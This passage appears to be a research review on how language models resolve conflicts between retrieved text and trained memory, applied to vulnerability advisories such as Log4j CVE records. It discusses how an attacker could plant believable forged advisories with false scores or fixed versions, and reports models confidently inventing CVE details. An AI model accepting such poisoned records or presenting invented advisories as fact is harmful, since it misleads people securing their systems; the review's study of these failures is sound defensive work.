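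This matters for advisories because a correction often has to repeat what it corrects. A notice that Apache raised the score of CVE-2021-45046 from 3.7 to 9.0 contains both numbers, and a notice that 2.15.0 was an incomplete fix has to name 2.15.0. As Kortukov and colleagues point out, the result may also explain why the models that Xie and colleagues tested were more likely to keep their trained-in answers when the prompt included a passage supporting those answers. It's less clear how much the result applies to a well-written correction. "Raised from 3.7 to 9.0" labels the first number as superseded, and a model might handle that better than a stray name at the end of a passage. An operator could strip superseded values out of advisories before the model reads them, but the blanking test suggests that the gain would be modest.

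The nearest measurement of how often real pages repeat old answers uses FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current facts, each with a web page that contains the answer. For questions whose answers change over time, Kortukov and colleagues found the model's closed-book answer on the page in 23% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. Between 44% and 62% of those answers were wrong. Multiplying the two figures for each model shows that the page contained a wrong remembered answer for roughly 10% to 21% of the questions. The rate might well be higher for advisories, because they are short documents about changes, whereas many of the web pages would mention the old answer only as history.

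### Whether changing facts are harder to update

Vulnerability data would be especially affected if models held on to changing facts more tightly than to stable ones. Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether they do, and *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) set out to reproduce both. In the first, which used a question set called DynamicQA, external text was less likely to alter models' answers about changing facts than about stable ones. In the second, which used a benchmark called MULAN, changing facts were easier to update.

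Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers identified changing facts. DynamicQA used Wikipedia edit counts as a proxy for change, so many of its supposedly changing facts had never changed. Both studies also stopped at models of about 7 billion parameters. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025), which built two benchmarks of text whose facts evolve, found that models had difficulty with drifting knowledge and with conflicts between memory and text. This supports the general worry but does not show whether change itself makes models cling to a fact. For CVE data, an experimenter could avoid the proxy because the NVD's edit log records which facts changed and when.

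### Outdated programming interfaces

The closest technical equivalent of an advisory is a notice that a programming function no longer exists. A developer who pastes such a notice into a prompt expects the model to write code without the function. Bae and colleagues tested this on Python exercises with three sizes of Llama 3. They had the model solve an exercise, identified the functions and operators in its solution, and then gave it the exercise again with one of three notices at the top of the prompt.

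- A function that the solution used has been removed and can no longer be called.
- A function has been deprecated, and a new function with a slightly different name does exactly the same thing.
- An operator, such as a plus sign, has been removed.

Some notices presented the change as a feature of the latest version of Python, and others asked the model to imagine a similar language. A solution counted as keeping the old form if it still used the withdrawn function or operator and, for the second notice, also lacked the replacement.

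| Model | Function removed | Replacement named | Operator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| Llama 3 3B | 84% | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 52% | 89% |

These rates are many times higher than those Kortukov and colleagues found, and they are the strongest evidence for the view from a technical task. One likely reason is that writing code gives a model more chances to fall back on its training. A program requires dozens of small choices, and the notice applies to only one of them, whereas a factual question is only about the thing that changed. Naming a replacement helped the largest model considerably, although in a further 14% of cases its code contained both the old function and the new one. An advisory that names the fixed version may likewise work better than one that only withdraws the previous advice.

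However, the notices were all invented, and some were hard to believe. Python is not going to remove the plus sign, so a model that keeps using it is arguably right. The objection to swapped names applies here almost unchanged. A test with real deprecations, from libraries that changed after a model's training cutoff, would be much more informative. The models were also small, and the larger ones followed the notices more often in this task.

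The same paper found the reverse effect of model size on factual questions, where the larger model kept its own answer more often. How well known the fact was also had a very large effect. After a sentence giving a false capital for a country, Llama 3 8B kept its own answer 99% of the time, against 35% for the 1B model. When the sentence was worded as news, saying the city "has just become" the capital, the 8B model still kept its answer 96% of the time. For Olympic gold medallists, whom few documents mention, the 8B model kept its answer 9% of the time and the 1B model never did.

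### Detecting and steering the conflict inside the model

If a conflict is detectable in a model's internal state, a developer could in principle catch it before the answer reaches the user. Bae and colleagues looked for such a signal with linear probes, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers passed between a model's layers. They trained a separate probe for each layer, using that layer's state as the model produced the first word of its response.

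Within the programming exercises, the probes were right nearly 100% of the time from the early or middle layers onwards. But the data had equal numbers of conflicting and true statements, so a probe could have succeeded partly by recognising the wording of the notices. In a harder test, probes trained on capitals and medallists and applied to code did no better than chance at most layers. The best result was 80.65%, at one layer of the 8B model. A few layers of the two smaller models also beat chance but reached only about 61%, so the signs of a general representation of conflict were strongest in the largest model.

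Steering means changing those internal numbers while the model is running. Bae and colleagues took the average difference between the model's states with and without a conflict, kept the part that lay along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it. Among responses that had not already used the desired source, they counted how many switched to it. On the two sets of programming exercises, steering the 8B model towards its memory worked in 26% and 20% of cases, while steering it towards the notice worked in 11% and 6%. A model given a corrected advisory would need steering towards the notice, and at these rates most stale answers would remain.

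### What this predicts for a well-known vulnerability

This view predicts stale answers in cases like Log4j, whose recommended version changed three times in seventeen days. Suppose a model answers 2.16.0 without retrieved documents, and the retriever then returns Apache's current advisory. Because the vulnerability is famous, the old answer should be firmly fixed in the model. The advisory also has to mention superseded versions to explain their flaws, and the prompt may also contain an outdated post.

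The view predicts that the model will keep 2.16.0 more often than it would keep an old version of an obscure library after a correction of the same form, and more often when the advisory mentions 2.16.0 than when that mention has been removed. The size of the effect probably depends on the task. For a direct question with one clear advisory in the prompt, the results on real documents suggest a rate of a few per cent, perhaps reaching 10% or 20% where the old version is mentioned. Writing the file that lists a Java project's dependencies is closer to the programming exercises, and there the model could keep the old version number much more often, even just after correctly explaining that the user should upgrade.

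## The view that the conditions of the conflict decide

The experiments behind the two opposing views used prompts that differed in what the model had already said, how the question was worded and how believable the false text was. Some researchers have therefore concluded that models have no fixed tendency to trust either source, and that which one they follow depends on the conditions of each conflict. If so, a rate measured under one set of conditions is a poor guide to the rate under another. The evidence again comes from general question answering, with one set of questions about drug doses and none about vulnerabilities.

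### Three conditions

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026) states this view most explicitly. It sorts conflicts by their conditions into three "regimes" and names the factor that should matter most in each.

1. A lone document. The prompt contains a document and a question, and nothing brings up the model's own answer. The quality of the document should matter most.
2. A document after commitment. The model has already given its own answer when it meets a document that contradicts it. How well the model learned the fact should matter most.
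3. An instruction about sources. The task tells the model to use only the document, or only its own knowledge. The instruction should outweigh everything else.

On this account, Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both studied single documents, and their results differed because their passages were not equally coherent. The resistance that Xie and colleagues saw when they added a passage supporting the model's memory falls under the commitment condition, since both answers were then available. This is a plausible reading of the earlier results, but the study did not test the part about document quality, because all its false claims were flat, one-sentence statements.

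### What the three-condition study did and found

The study's author took 450 questions from PopQA and divided them into three equal groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page in a month. The obscure group had 27 to 373 views, the middle group 379 to 2,864, and the famous group from 2,893 to more than 490,000. For each question, the author picked a wrong answer of the right type, such as another film director, and stated it in one sentence. Five models then answered under several arrangements, for a total of 9,970 calls:

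- the question alone, to get the closed-book answer (2,250 calls);
- the false sentence followed by the question (2,250);
- the same, after a reminder in the same message of what the model had said (2,250);
- a conversation in which the closed-book answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed (2,220, after the author dropped six questions);
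- for 100 of the questions, an instruction to use only the document or to use the model's own knowledge (1,000).

The table gives each model's closed-book accuracy and then how often it adopted the false answer.

| Model | Correct closed-book | Lone document | After a reminder | After its own earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99% | 94% | 85% | 8% |
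| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96% | 80% | 53% | 71% |

Instructions had by far the largest effect. All five models adopted the false answer almost every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, even though the document contained the same false sentence. Gemini hardly resisted after commitment but resisted readily when told to use its own knowledge, so it seems to defer more by default than because it is unable to resist.

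The effect of commitment is less certain than it appears in the table. Unlike the lone-document prompt, the two-turn conversation also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may explain some of the fall for Claude and GPT-5.5. The instruction to use the model's own knowledge likewise included a warning that the document might contain errors. DeepSeek's 53% also overstates how much it relied on memory, since about a quarter of its responses gave neither answer.

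*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a cleaner test of commitment. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and asked again. In half the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it could not. Some of the changes in the hidden version are random variation between two attempts, but the gap is large and the prompts were otherwise nearly identical. In the same experiments, however, the models gave contradicting advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified, which may be why Claude and GPT-5.5 still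 gave way in most cases after committing themselves.

The three-condition study has other limits. Its conflicts are single sentences about stable trivia, mostly the directors, writers and genres of creative works, whereas advisories are longer, give reasons, and describe facts that change. A single author wrote the study and promises to release the code and raw responses only on publication. Results from constructed conflicts may also not carry over to real retrieval. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject a text, and that conflicts with memory are rare among documents retrieved to check real claims. Such conflicts are probably more common for vulnerabilities, because their records change often.

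### How well known the fact is

After committing to an answer, most models abandoned it less often when the subject was famous. Claude adopted the false answer for 95% of obscure subjects, 88% of the middle group and 72% of famous ones. GPT-5.5's rates were almost the same, and Llama's fell from 85% for obscure subjects to 54% for famous ones. With a single document, fame made little difference except in Llama, whose rate fell from 95% to 72%. The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts after commitment, but that is its rate for obscure facts. The results table lists 71.0% for famous ones.

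The author also fitted a logistic regression for each model. This estimates how the odds of adopting the document's answer, rather than keeping the model's own, change with page views. A model that adopts the document's answer 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. The coefficient β was between −0.38 and −0.50 per unit of the natural logarithm of monthly views, which means that

new odds = old odds × e^β

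each time the views grow by a factor of about 2.7. The odds therefore fall by 31% to 40% at each such step. Claude's coefficient was −0.39. If it follows the document 95% of the time for one subject, the formula predicts 89% for a subject with ten times as many views and 76% for one with a hundred times as many. Gemini's coefficient was the steepest but also the least certain, and its gradient loses significance if responses that gave neither answer count as a separate outcome.

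Page views are only a stand-in for what a model knows. The models got 38% to 60% of the questions wrong closed-book, so many of the answers they had "committed" to were mistakes and perhaps guesses. The regression does not separate these from answers the model knew, so part of the gradient may be the difference between knowing and guessing. In the reminder test, Llama adopted the false answer in 57% of cases where its own answer had been right and in 83% of cases where it had been wrong, though the other four models showed no clear difference.

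Fame also matters when the model has not already committed to an answer. When Bae and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a single false sentence, it kept its own answer much more often for capitals than for Olympic medallists. National capitals are far better known than most of the "famous" subjects in PopQA, so fame might have an effect with lone documents too if the facts are famous enough.

In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) looked for the same pattern in 31 open-weight models, using 47,299 prompts that each stated a false capital. They estimated how familiar a country was from how often its name occurs in ordinary text. 17 of the models clearly answered from memory more often when the country was familiar. The effect disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3 14B and 32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two saw so much training data that they learned even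 rare countries well, or that the word counts do not match the models' training data. A simpler reason may be that the two models almost never answered from memory with this wording of the question, which left little variation for familiarity to explain.

### Confidence and believable numbers

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the model's confidence directly, as the average probability it gave to the words of its closed-book answer. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the document by varying degrees, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with ones that ranged from slightly wrong to comical.

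The further a document's value lay from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Confidence had a similar but modest effect. For every 10-point rise in the probability of its closed-book answer, a model adopted the document's answer between 1 and 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower adoption by only 45 points.

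Wu and colleagues used the same questions to measure how often models accept a false document and how often they reject a true one. When the model was right and the document wrong, Claude 3 Opus adopted the false answer in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 61%. When the document was right and the model wrong, the six models adopted the correction in 79% to 90% of cases and kept their own answer in 4% to 7%. So these 2024 models could distinguish true documents from false ones to some extent. But many of the false values were absurd, and an attacker would choose believable ones.

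Many false values in vulnerability data would be believable. CVSS scores stop at 10, which limits how far a forged score can be from the true one. Lowering the score of CVE-2021-45046 from 9.0 to 3.7, for example, multiplies it by about 0.4, well within the range that Wu and colleagues tested. Apache's real correction raised the score from 3.7 to 9.0. A false version number can be even closer to the true one, as 2.16.0 is to 2.17.1. A model that rejected surprising values would therefore reject real corrections as well as forgeries.

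Wu and colleagues tried a remedy that shows the same trade-off. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the confidence a document usually adds, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. Cases in which the model wrongly adopted the document's answer fell from 30% to 11% of the total, but cases in which it failed to accept a correct document rose from 2% to 8.5%.

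### Facts that have changed

A fact that has changed probably appears in the training data in several versions. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that three models of about 7 billion parameters accepted a new answer less easily when they had learned competing ones. The researchers collected 2,500 questions about stable facts, 2,495 about facts that editors had revised and 694 about disputed facts, taken from reversed edits to controversial Wikipedia articles. For the stable and revised facts, they replaced the answer in a Wikipedia passage with a similar name. For the disputed facts, they used passages from the rival versions.

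| Model | Switched to the passage's answer: stable facts | Revised facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61% | 45% | 60% |

The number of edits predicted resistance somewhat better than popularity did, but the regression explained only 14% of the variation. Llama 2 switched 17 points less often for revised facts than for stable ones, but it repeated its old answer only 3 points more often. Much of the rest of that gap must be responses that matched neither answer. The models answered few of the questions correctly without a passage, so many of the old answers were probably guesses.

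Later results don't settle the matter. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found DynamicQA and MULAN each reproducible on its own data. But they point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 revised facts had an edit count of only 2, which could reflect a corrected spelling. They also ran MULAN's test on three sizes of Gemma 3. Changing facts were easier to update than stable ones in the 4B model, but the difference was less than a point in the 1B and 12B models. *Three Regimes* found no effect of edits after accounting for popularity, though it counted edits to the subject's whole entry rather than to the fact in question.

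The model's training data may contain both 3.7 and 9.0 as scores for CVE-2021-45046, but it is unclear whether the competing scores would make the model's answer harder or easier to displace. Dey and colleagues call the general question open.

### The wording of the task

An instruction to answer from memory works less well against a full passage than against a single sentence. In *Task Matters*, the source of the instruction condition, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicting facts the same and varied the model's task. Conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Under a similar instruction, GPT-5.5 adopted a single contradicting sentence only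 6% of the time.

The models and scoring differ, so the gap can't be attributed to passage length alone. Sun and colleagues also used questions with more than one acceptable answer, and a model that switched between acceptable answers wasn't really deceived. Still, a forged advisory would normally be a plausible passage rather than a bare sentence. The opposite instruction, to rely solely on the passage, also worked imperfectly. Under it, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model than when it agreed with the model.

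The wording of a question can matter as much as an explicit instruction. Fouilhé and colleagues put the same false statement about a country's capital before differently worded prompts. Neither of the following prompts mentioned sources, but Qwen3 14B chose the capital it had learned in training in 0% of cases when asked "What is the capital of Poland?" (or the equivalent for another country), and in 95% when completing "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

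Other small changes also had large effects. Replacing the single sentence with a coherent passage raised the rate of following the text in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Stating the false claim twice brought the rate to between 85% and 97% in every size of Pythia, an older family of open models. Placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the rate from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B but lowered it by as much as 39 points in some newer models.

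These results support the view that the conditions of the conflict decide the outcome, but they count against a scheme with only three conditions. The scheme does not predict the effect of "Of course" or of a paragraph on plant cells. The researchers gave the models raw text to complete, without the formatting that chat assistants receive, so these effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

### Memory heads and context heads

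Research on the internal workings of language models suggests why conditions matter so much. These models process a prompt in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model produces the next one. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced this flow in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They told each model that the capital of France is Rome, asked it for the capital, and recorded how the probability of each answer changed when they disabled parts of the network.

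Information about the question arrived first. In later layers, some heads, which Jin and colleagues called memory heads, brought in "Paris" from what the model had learned. Others, which they called context heads, copied "Rome" from the prompt. Across eight models, disabling the context heads raised the average share of answers taken from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and disabling the memory heads raised the average share taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

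When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence, GPT-2 XL chose the remembered capital 97.6% of the time, copying it from the true sentence instead of recalling it. Such copying may explain what Kortukov and colleagues saw when a passage mentioned the model's old answer. A model could likewise copy a superseded value from a correction that repeats it.

However, the same head can favour the model's trained-in knowledge in a short conflict and the text in a longer one. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, studied a small Gemma model and picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the text's answer when the false claim was a single sentence. When the same kind of claim was made in a coherent passage, removing one of these heads lowered that probability by 0.17, and removing another lowered it by 0.13.

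Interventions also interfered with each other. With coherent passages, disabling the three most useful components raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but disabling ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues got better results by choosing heads that had the same effect in every type of conflict. Such a method, if tuned on one-sentence conflicts, could have the opposite effect on real advisories.

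### Predictions for a famous and an obscure CVE

The table applies these results to a document that gives a false score or fixed version. Every entry is an inference from general question answering, not a measurement on CVE records. The percentages are for a model that behaves like Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5.

| Condition | Famous CVE, such as CVE-2021-44228 | Obscure CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Lone document | Adopts the claim nearly always; a model like Llama 4 might resist in a quarter of cases | Adopts it nearly always |
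| Document after the model has answered | Adopts it in about 70% of cases | Adopts it in about 95% |
| Told to use only the document | Adopts it nearly always | Adopts it nearly always |
| Told to use its own knowledge, one-sentence claim | Adopts it in under 5% of cases | Adopts it in about 10% if the model has an answer of its own, and possibly far more if not |
| Told to use its own knowledge, full and plausible advisory | May adopt it in half of cases or more | Probably adopts it in most cases |

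The right-hand column is less reliable. Even the least popular subject in PopQA has a Wikipedia page, but most vulnerabilities don't, and if a model has no closed-book answer, the retrieved data has nothing to conflict with. How often that happens depends on how much models have memorized about individual CVEs.

Which row applies depends on how a developer builds the system. A program that searches before the model responds creates the lone-document condition. If its prompt tells the model to answer from the retrieved text, as many do, it creates the document-only condition instead. An assistant that answers from memory and searches only when the user objects creates the commitment condition. So the same model could accept a forged notice about Log4j in one product and reject it in another. But the product that rejected the forgery would also be more likely to reject Apache's real correction,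 because none of these conditions depends on whether the document is true.

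## How much models remember about individual vulnerabilities

The dispute over whether models defer too readily to retrieved data or rely too heavily on their training concerns only the vulnerabilities they remember, because a model has no knowledge of the others that could conflict with the data. Most of the evidence on how many vulnerabilities models remember comes from vulnerability data, but almost all of it is from models released in 2025 or earlier.

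Models probably remember few individual vulnerabilities. The CVE list has more than 300,000 records, and *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's ability to answer a factual question depends on how many training documents relate to that question. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still treats the loss of rarely mentioned facts as an open problem.

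### Advisories for real and invented identifiers

The most direct test is to give a model an identifier and ask what it refers to. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT between April and June 2024 in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*. They drew 100 real CVE identifiers at random from GitHub's advisory database, generated 100 fake ones in the same format with a program, and checked that none of the fakes were in the NVD. For each identifier, they asked for a title, the affected product and versions, the severity, the type of weakness, the publication date and a description.

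One person then judged that a reader might believe the advisories for 96% of the real identifiers and 97% of the invented ones. The same person compared the advisories for real identifiers with the true descriptions and rated 95 of the 100 "totally different", three "quite different" and two "somewhat different". When the researchers asked whether the invented identifiers were real or fake, ChatGPT did not flag any as fake.

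Believability was a weak standard, though. The rater rejected an advisory if its publication year differed from the year in the identifier, but a model can copy that year, and some real records fail the check. For example, GitHub's database gives a publication date of May 2022 for CVE-2016-3722, a vulnerability in the Jenkins build server that the paper uses as an example. The prompt also told ChatGPT to return only the labelled fields, which discouraged it from saying it didn't know. Even so, a model that remembered the vulnerabilities would have described more of them correctly.

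ChatGPT did far better in the other direction, naming the right identifier for 94 of the 100 real advisories when given their text. One possible explanation is that a product name, a version number and a faulty parameter seldom occur together in more than one record, so a description containing them can lead a model to the identifier. *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (2026) explains that an identifier consists of the year in which someone reserved it and a sequence number. A model can get from that to the product only if it has learned the exact string.

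However, the 94% may not measure memory. The example record in the paper begins with a field containing the identifier, and Abdullah and colleagues do not mention removing it before asking ChatGPT for the identifier. If the field was still there, ChatGPT could have copied the answer. Its six errors are some evidence against this, since copying is easy. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the advisories it had written for real identifiers, which lacked this field, it returned the original identifier for only one in 100. That result would be unsurprising whether ChatGPT had copied or remembered the earlier answers, because most of those advisories described flaws it had made up.

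In *OmniVul*, Kandalam, Duong and colleagues ran a harder, related test. They gave five models vulnerable Linux kernel code, along with the file names and the expected faulty behaviour, and asked each for five candidate identifiers in order of likelihood. They then repeated the test with search results in the prompt. GPT-4o ran the searches for every model, so differences in search ability did not affect the comparison.

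| Model | Right first, no search | Right in top five, no search | Right first, with search | Right in top five, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 5.8% | 46.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 22.1% | 50.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 5.8% | 50.8% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% | 47.4% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Code is a poorer clue than an advisory, so these figures don't refute the 94%. But the researchers chose vulnerabilities with unusually rich documentation, including patches, exploits and discussions, so models would presumably do worse on typical ones.

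### Guesses built from the form of an identifier

A model that doesn't recognise a CVE identifier can still give a date that matches the year in it and describe a common kind of flaw in a plausible product. Simoni and Saracino, in *Cybersecurity with LLMs and RAGs*, asked three models about CVE-2019-15949, a flaw in the monitoring program Nagios XI that lets an attacker run commands with full privileges. GPT-4 described a flaw in the database tool phpMyAdmin, GPT-3.5 described one in the Apache web server, and Mixtral described one related to Imminent Monitor, a remote administration tool. Each answer was specific, and none was worded as a guess.

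On a set of 50 CVE questions, GPT-4 scored 50% accuracy and Mixtral 51%, far better than ChatGPT did with GitHub's identifiers. The vulnerabilities may have been better known, or the scoring more lenient. The scoring can't have been a simple count of right answers, because 51% of 50 is not a whole number. Despite its 50% accuracy, GPT-4's answers averaged 0.83 in similarity to the reference answers. An answer written in the usual style of an advisory resembles the correct one even when it names the wrong product.

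A model can also guess correctly and so appear to know more than it does. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *SECURE*, wrote 466 true-or-false questions about vulnerabilities from 2024, after the training cutoff of every model they tested. Without a document, a model should have declined to answer. In one of their examples, ChatGPT-3.5 chose an answer despite an instruction to return "X" when it was not confident. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a model without documents scored 59.2% on true-or-false questions about unseen vulnerabilities. The model answered "false" every time, so its score is just the share of statements that were false.

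Severity ratings are just as easy to guess. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 31,000 CVE records and found that about 84% had an attack complexity rating of "low". A model that always answers "low" would therefore appear to remember that rating for about five in six vulnerabilities. The best model in the study, GPT-5, got 79% of the individual ratings right from descriptions without CVE identifiers. A correct rating is therefore much weaker evidence of memory than a correct product name or fixed version.

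When models mention CVE identifiers without being asked, most are wrong. In *BountyBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on finding real flaws in software, models mentioned at least one CVE identifier in 192 runs, and an identifier matched the flaw under test in 49 of them, about a quarter. Models may have copied some of the matching identifiers, since in one version of the task the title of the vulnerability report could contain the identifier. Three of the matching runs succeeded at the task, and all three involved such a title.

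### Signs of real recall

Models do remember some vulnerabilities. Simoni and Saracino asked two small models for the identifier of EternalBlue, a famous flaw in Windows, and recorded the probability of each piece of text as the models produced it. Mistral 7B gave the right answer, CVE-2017-0144, with a probability of at least 98.5% for every digit. Gemma 2B answered CVE-2017-0152, and its probabilities for the last four digits were 74%, 40%, 28% and 20%. Multiplying the probabilities of all eight digits gives

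0.9995 × 0.9984 × 0.627 × 0.524 × 0.742 × 0.396 × 0.284 × 0.204 ≈ 0.006,

so Gemma gave its complete number a probability of about 0.6%, against nearly 99% for Mistral. The two answers were worded with equal assurance. An experimenter who can see the probabilities could therefore sometimes tell a memory from a guess when a user could not, although a model can also be confidently wrong.

Models also seem to recall some severity ratings when given an identifier. Jafarikhah and colleagues added the identifier to the description for 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024 and found that the models' ratings became much more accurate. They concluded that the models were recalling known ratings instead of working them out, so they left identifiers out of their main tests. This is the best evidence against the idea that models remember almost nothing about individual CVEs, since a year and a sequence number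 can hardly help with the ratings in any other way. But the researchers do not report how large the improvement was or which models improved. The description may also have helped the models recall records that they could not have recalled from the identifier alone.

Another example comes from *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. In one exercise, DeepSeek V3.2 usually named the relevant CVE in its first response after learning which version of Apache the target ran, but it was much less reliable at exploiting the flaw. A model can thus know which vulnerability affects a product without knowing the details that make up most of an advisory.

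### How LEA attributes an answer to its sources

In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) estimated how much of a model's answer comes from the question, the retrieved text and the model's memory when the model is given a document. They collected 500 vulnerabilities with CVSS scores above 8.5, 50 for each year from 2016 to 2025. They asked three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.2 3B, how an attacker could exploit each one.

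The method works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A model represents each token as a vector, and LEA uses the vectors from before the first layer, where the model has not yet related the tokens to one another. (In the later layers, nearly every vector is independent of the rest, so the test would find no connections.) It relies on the rank of a set of vectors, which is the size of the largest group in which no vector can be built by scaling and adding the others. Let Q be the vectors for the question, R those for the retrieved text and v the vector for one token of the answer. LEA makes two checks:

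1. Does adding v to Q raise the rank? If not, the question already contains what v represents, and LEA attributes the token to the question.
2. If it does, does adding v to Q and R together still raise the rank? If not, LEA attributes the token to the retrieved text. If it does, LEA attributes the token to memory.

Suppose the question contains "exploit", the retrieved text contains "SQL", and the answer contains "exploit", "SQL" and "VMware". LEA would attribute "exploit" to the question, "SQL" to the retrieved text and "VMware" to memory. It then calculates the share of the answer's tokens attributed to each source.

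In practice, the test probably comes close to checking whether words in the answer also appear in the question or document. The vectors have thousands of dimensions, but a question and a short CVE description have perhaps a few hundred tokens, so the vector for a new word will hardly ever be a combination of theirs by chance. The test would therefore count anything in the answer that is not in the question or document as "memory", including details the model made up.

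Fayyazi and colleagues' main example is CVE-2024-5756, an SQL injection flaw in the WordPress plugin Email Subscribers by Icegram Express. SQL injection lets an attacker add commands to a database query. The researchers prompted Gemma in four different ways and compared each answer with the true NVD description.

| Text in the prompt | Gemma's answer | Memory | Retrieved text | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
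| None | Remote code execution in VMware ESXi | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| A general definition of "CVE" | Remote code execution in VMware ESXi | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Another CVE's description | Unauthorised actions through the Digital Publications plugin for WordPress | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| The true description | SQL injection in the Icegram plugin | 35% | 55% | 10% |

Without the true description, Gemma described a flaw in a different company's server software, including the service an attacker would contact. The first and third rows have identical figures, although Gemma invented the first answer and took the third from the wrong record. LEA attributed most of the third answer to memory only because it compared that answer with the true description, which Gemma had not seen. If LEA had compared it with the record in the prompt instead, the answer would probably have appeared well grounded.

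Attribution therefore shows whether an answer matches a particular text, not whether the answer or the text is accurate. As an audit tool, LEA could flag an answer that differs from a trusted record, but someone would first have to establish that the record is reliable.

### Giving a model another vulnerability's record

In their most important test, Fayyazi and colleagues asked about all 500 vulnerabilities again, but gave each prompt the description of a different CVE whose identifier ended in the same digits. They chose these descriptions because they had seen ChatGPT's web search confuse such CVEs. When they asked ChatGPT about CVE-2027-30066, which does not exist, the search often returned records for CVEs from other years whose identifiers ended in 30066.

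The models relied on the wrong record about as much as on the right one, whether the vulnerability was old or new. An NVD description normally names the product and the flaw but not the CVE identifier, so there was little in the text to indicate the mismatch. A model could have noticed it only by remembering something about the vulnerability it was asked about. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that language models do not inherently distinguish individual CVEs.

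The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model that remembered the vulnerability might still have followed the wrong record, just as most models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed a single false sentence. To distinguish missing knowledge from deference to the record, the researchers would have needed to score each model's closed-book answers and then look only at the vulnerabilities it got right. LEA also doesn't distinguish answers that endorse a record from those that merely repeat its words.

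The same data offer weak evidence that the models remembered something about older vulnerabilities. LEA could distinguish answers written with the true description from those written without it in every case from 2025, which is after all three models' training cutoffs, but not in every case from earlier years. The models may have partly recalled some older vulnerabilities, so that their unaided answers shared enough words with the true description to pass for grounded ones. However, the smallest model made little use of some true descriptions, which could explain part of the difference.

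### Whether exposure during training helps

If models remembered individual CVEs, they should do better on those published before their training cutoff. *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage in penetration-testing tasks. But its prompts supplied the necessary information, so the models had to apply facts more than recall them.

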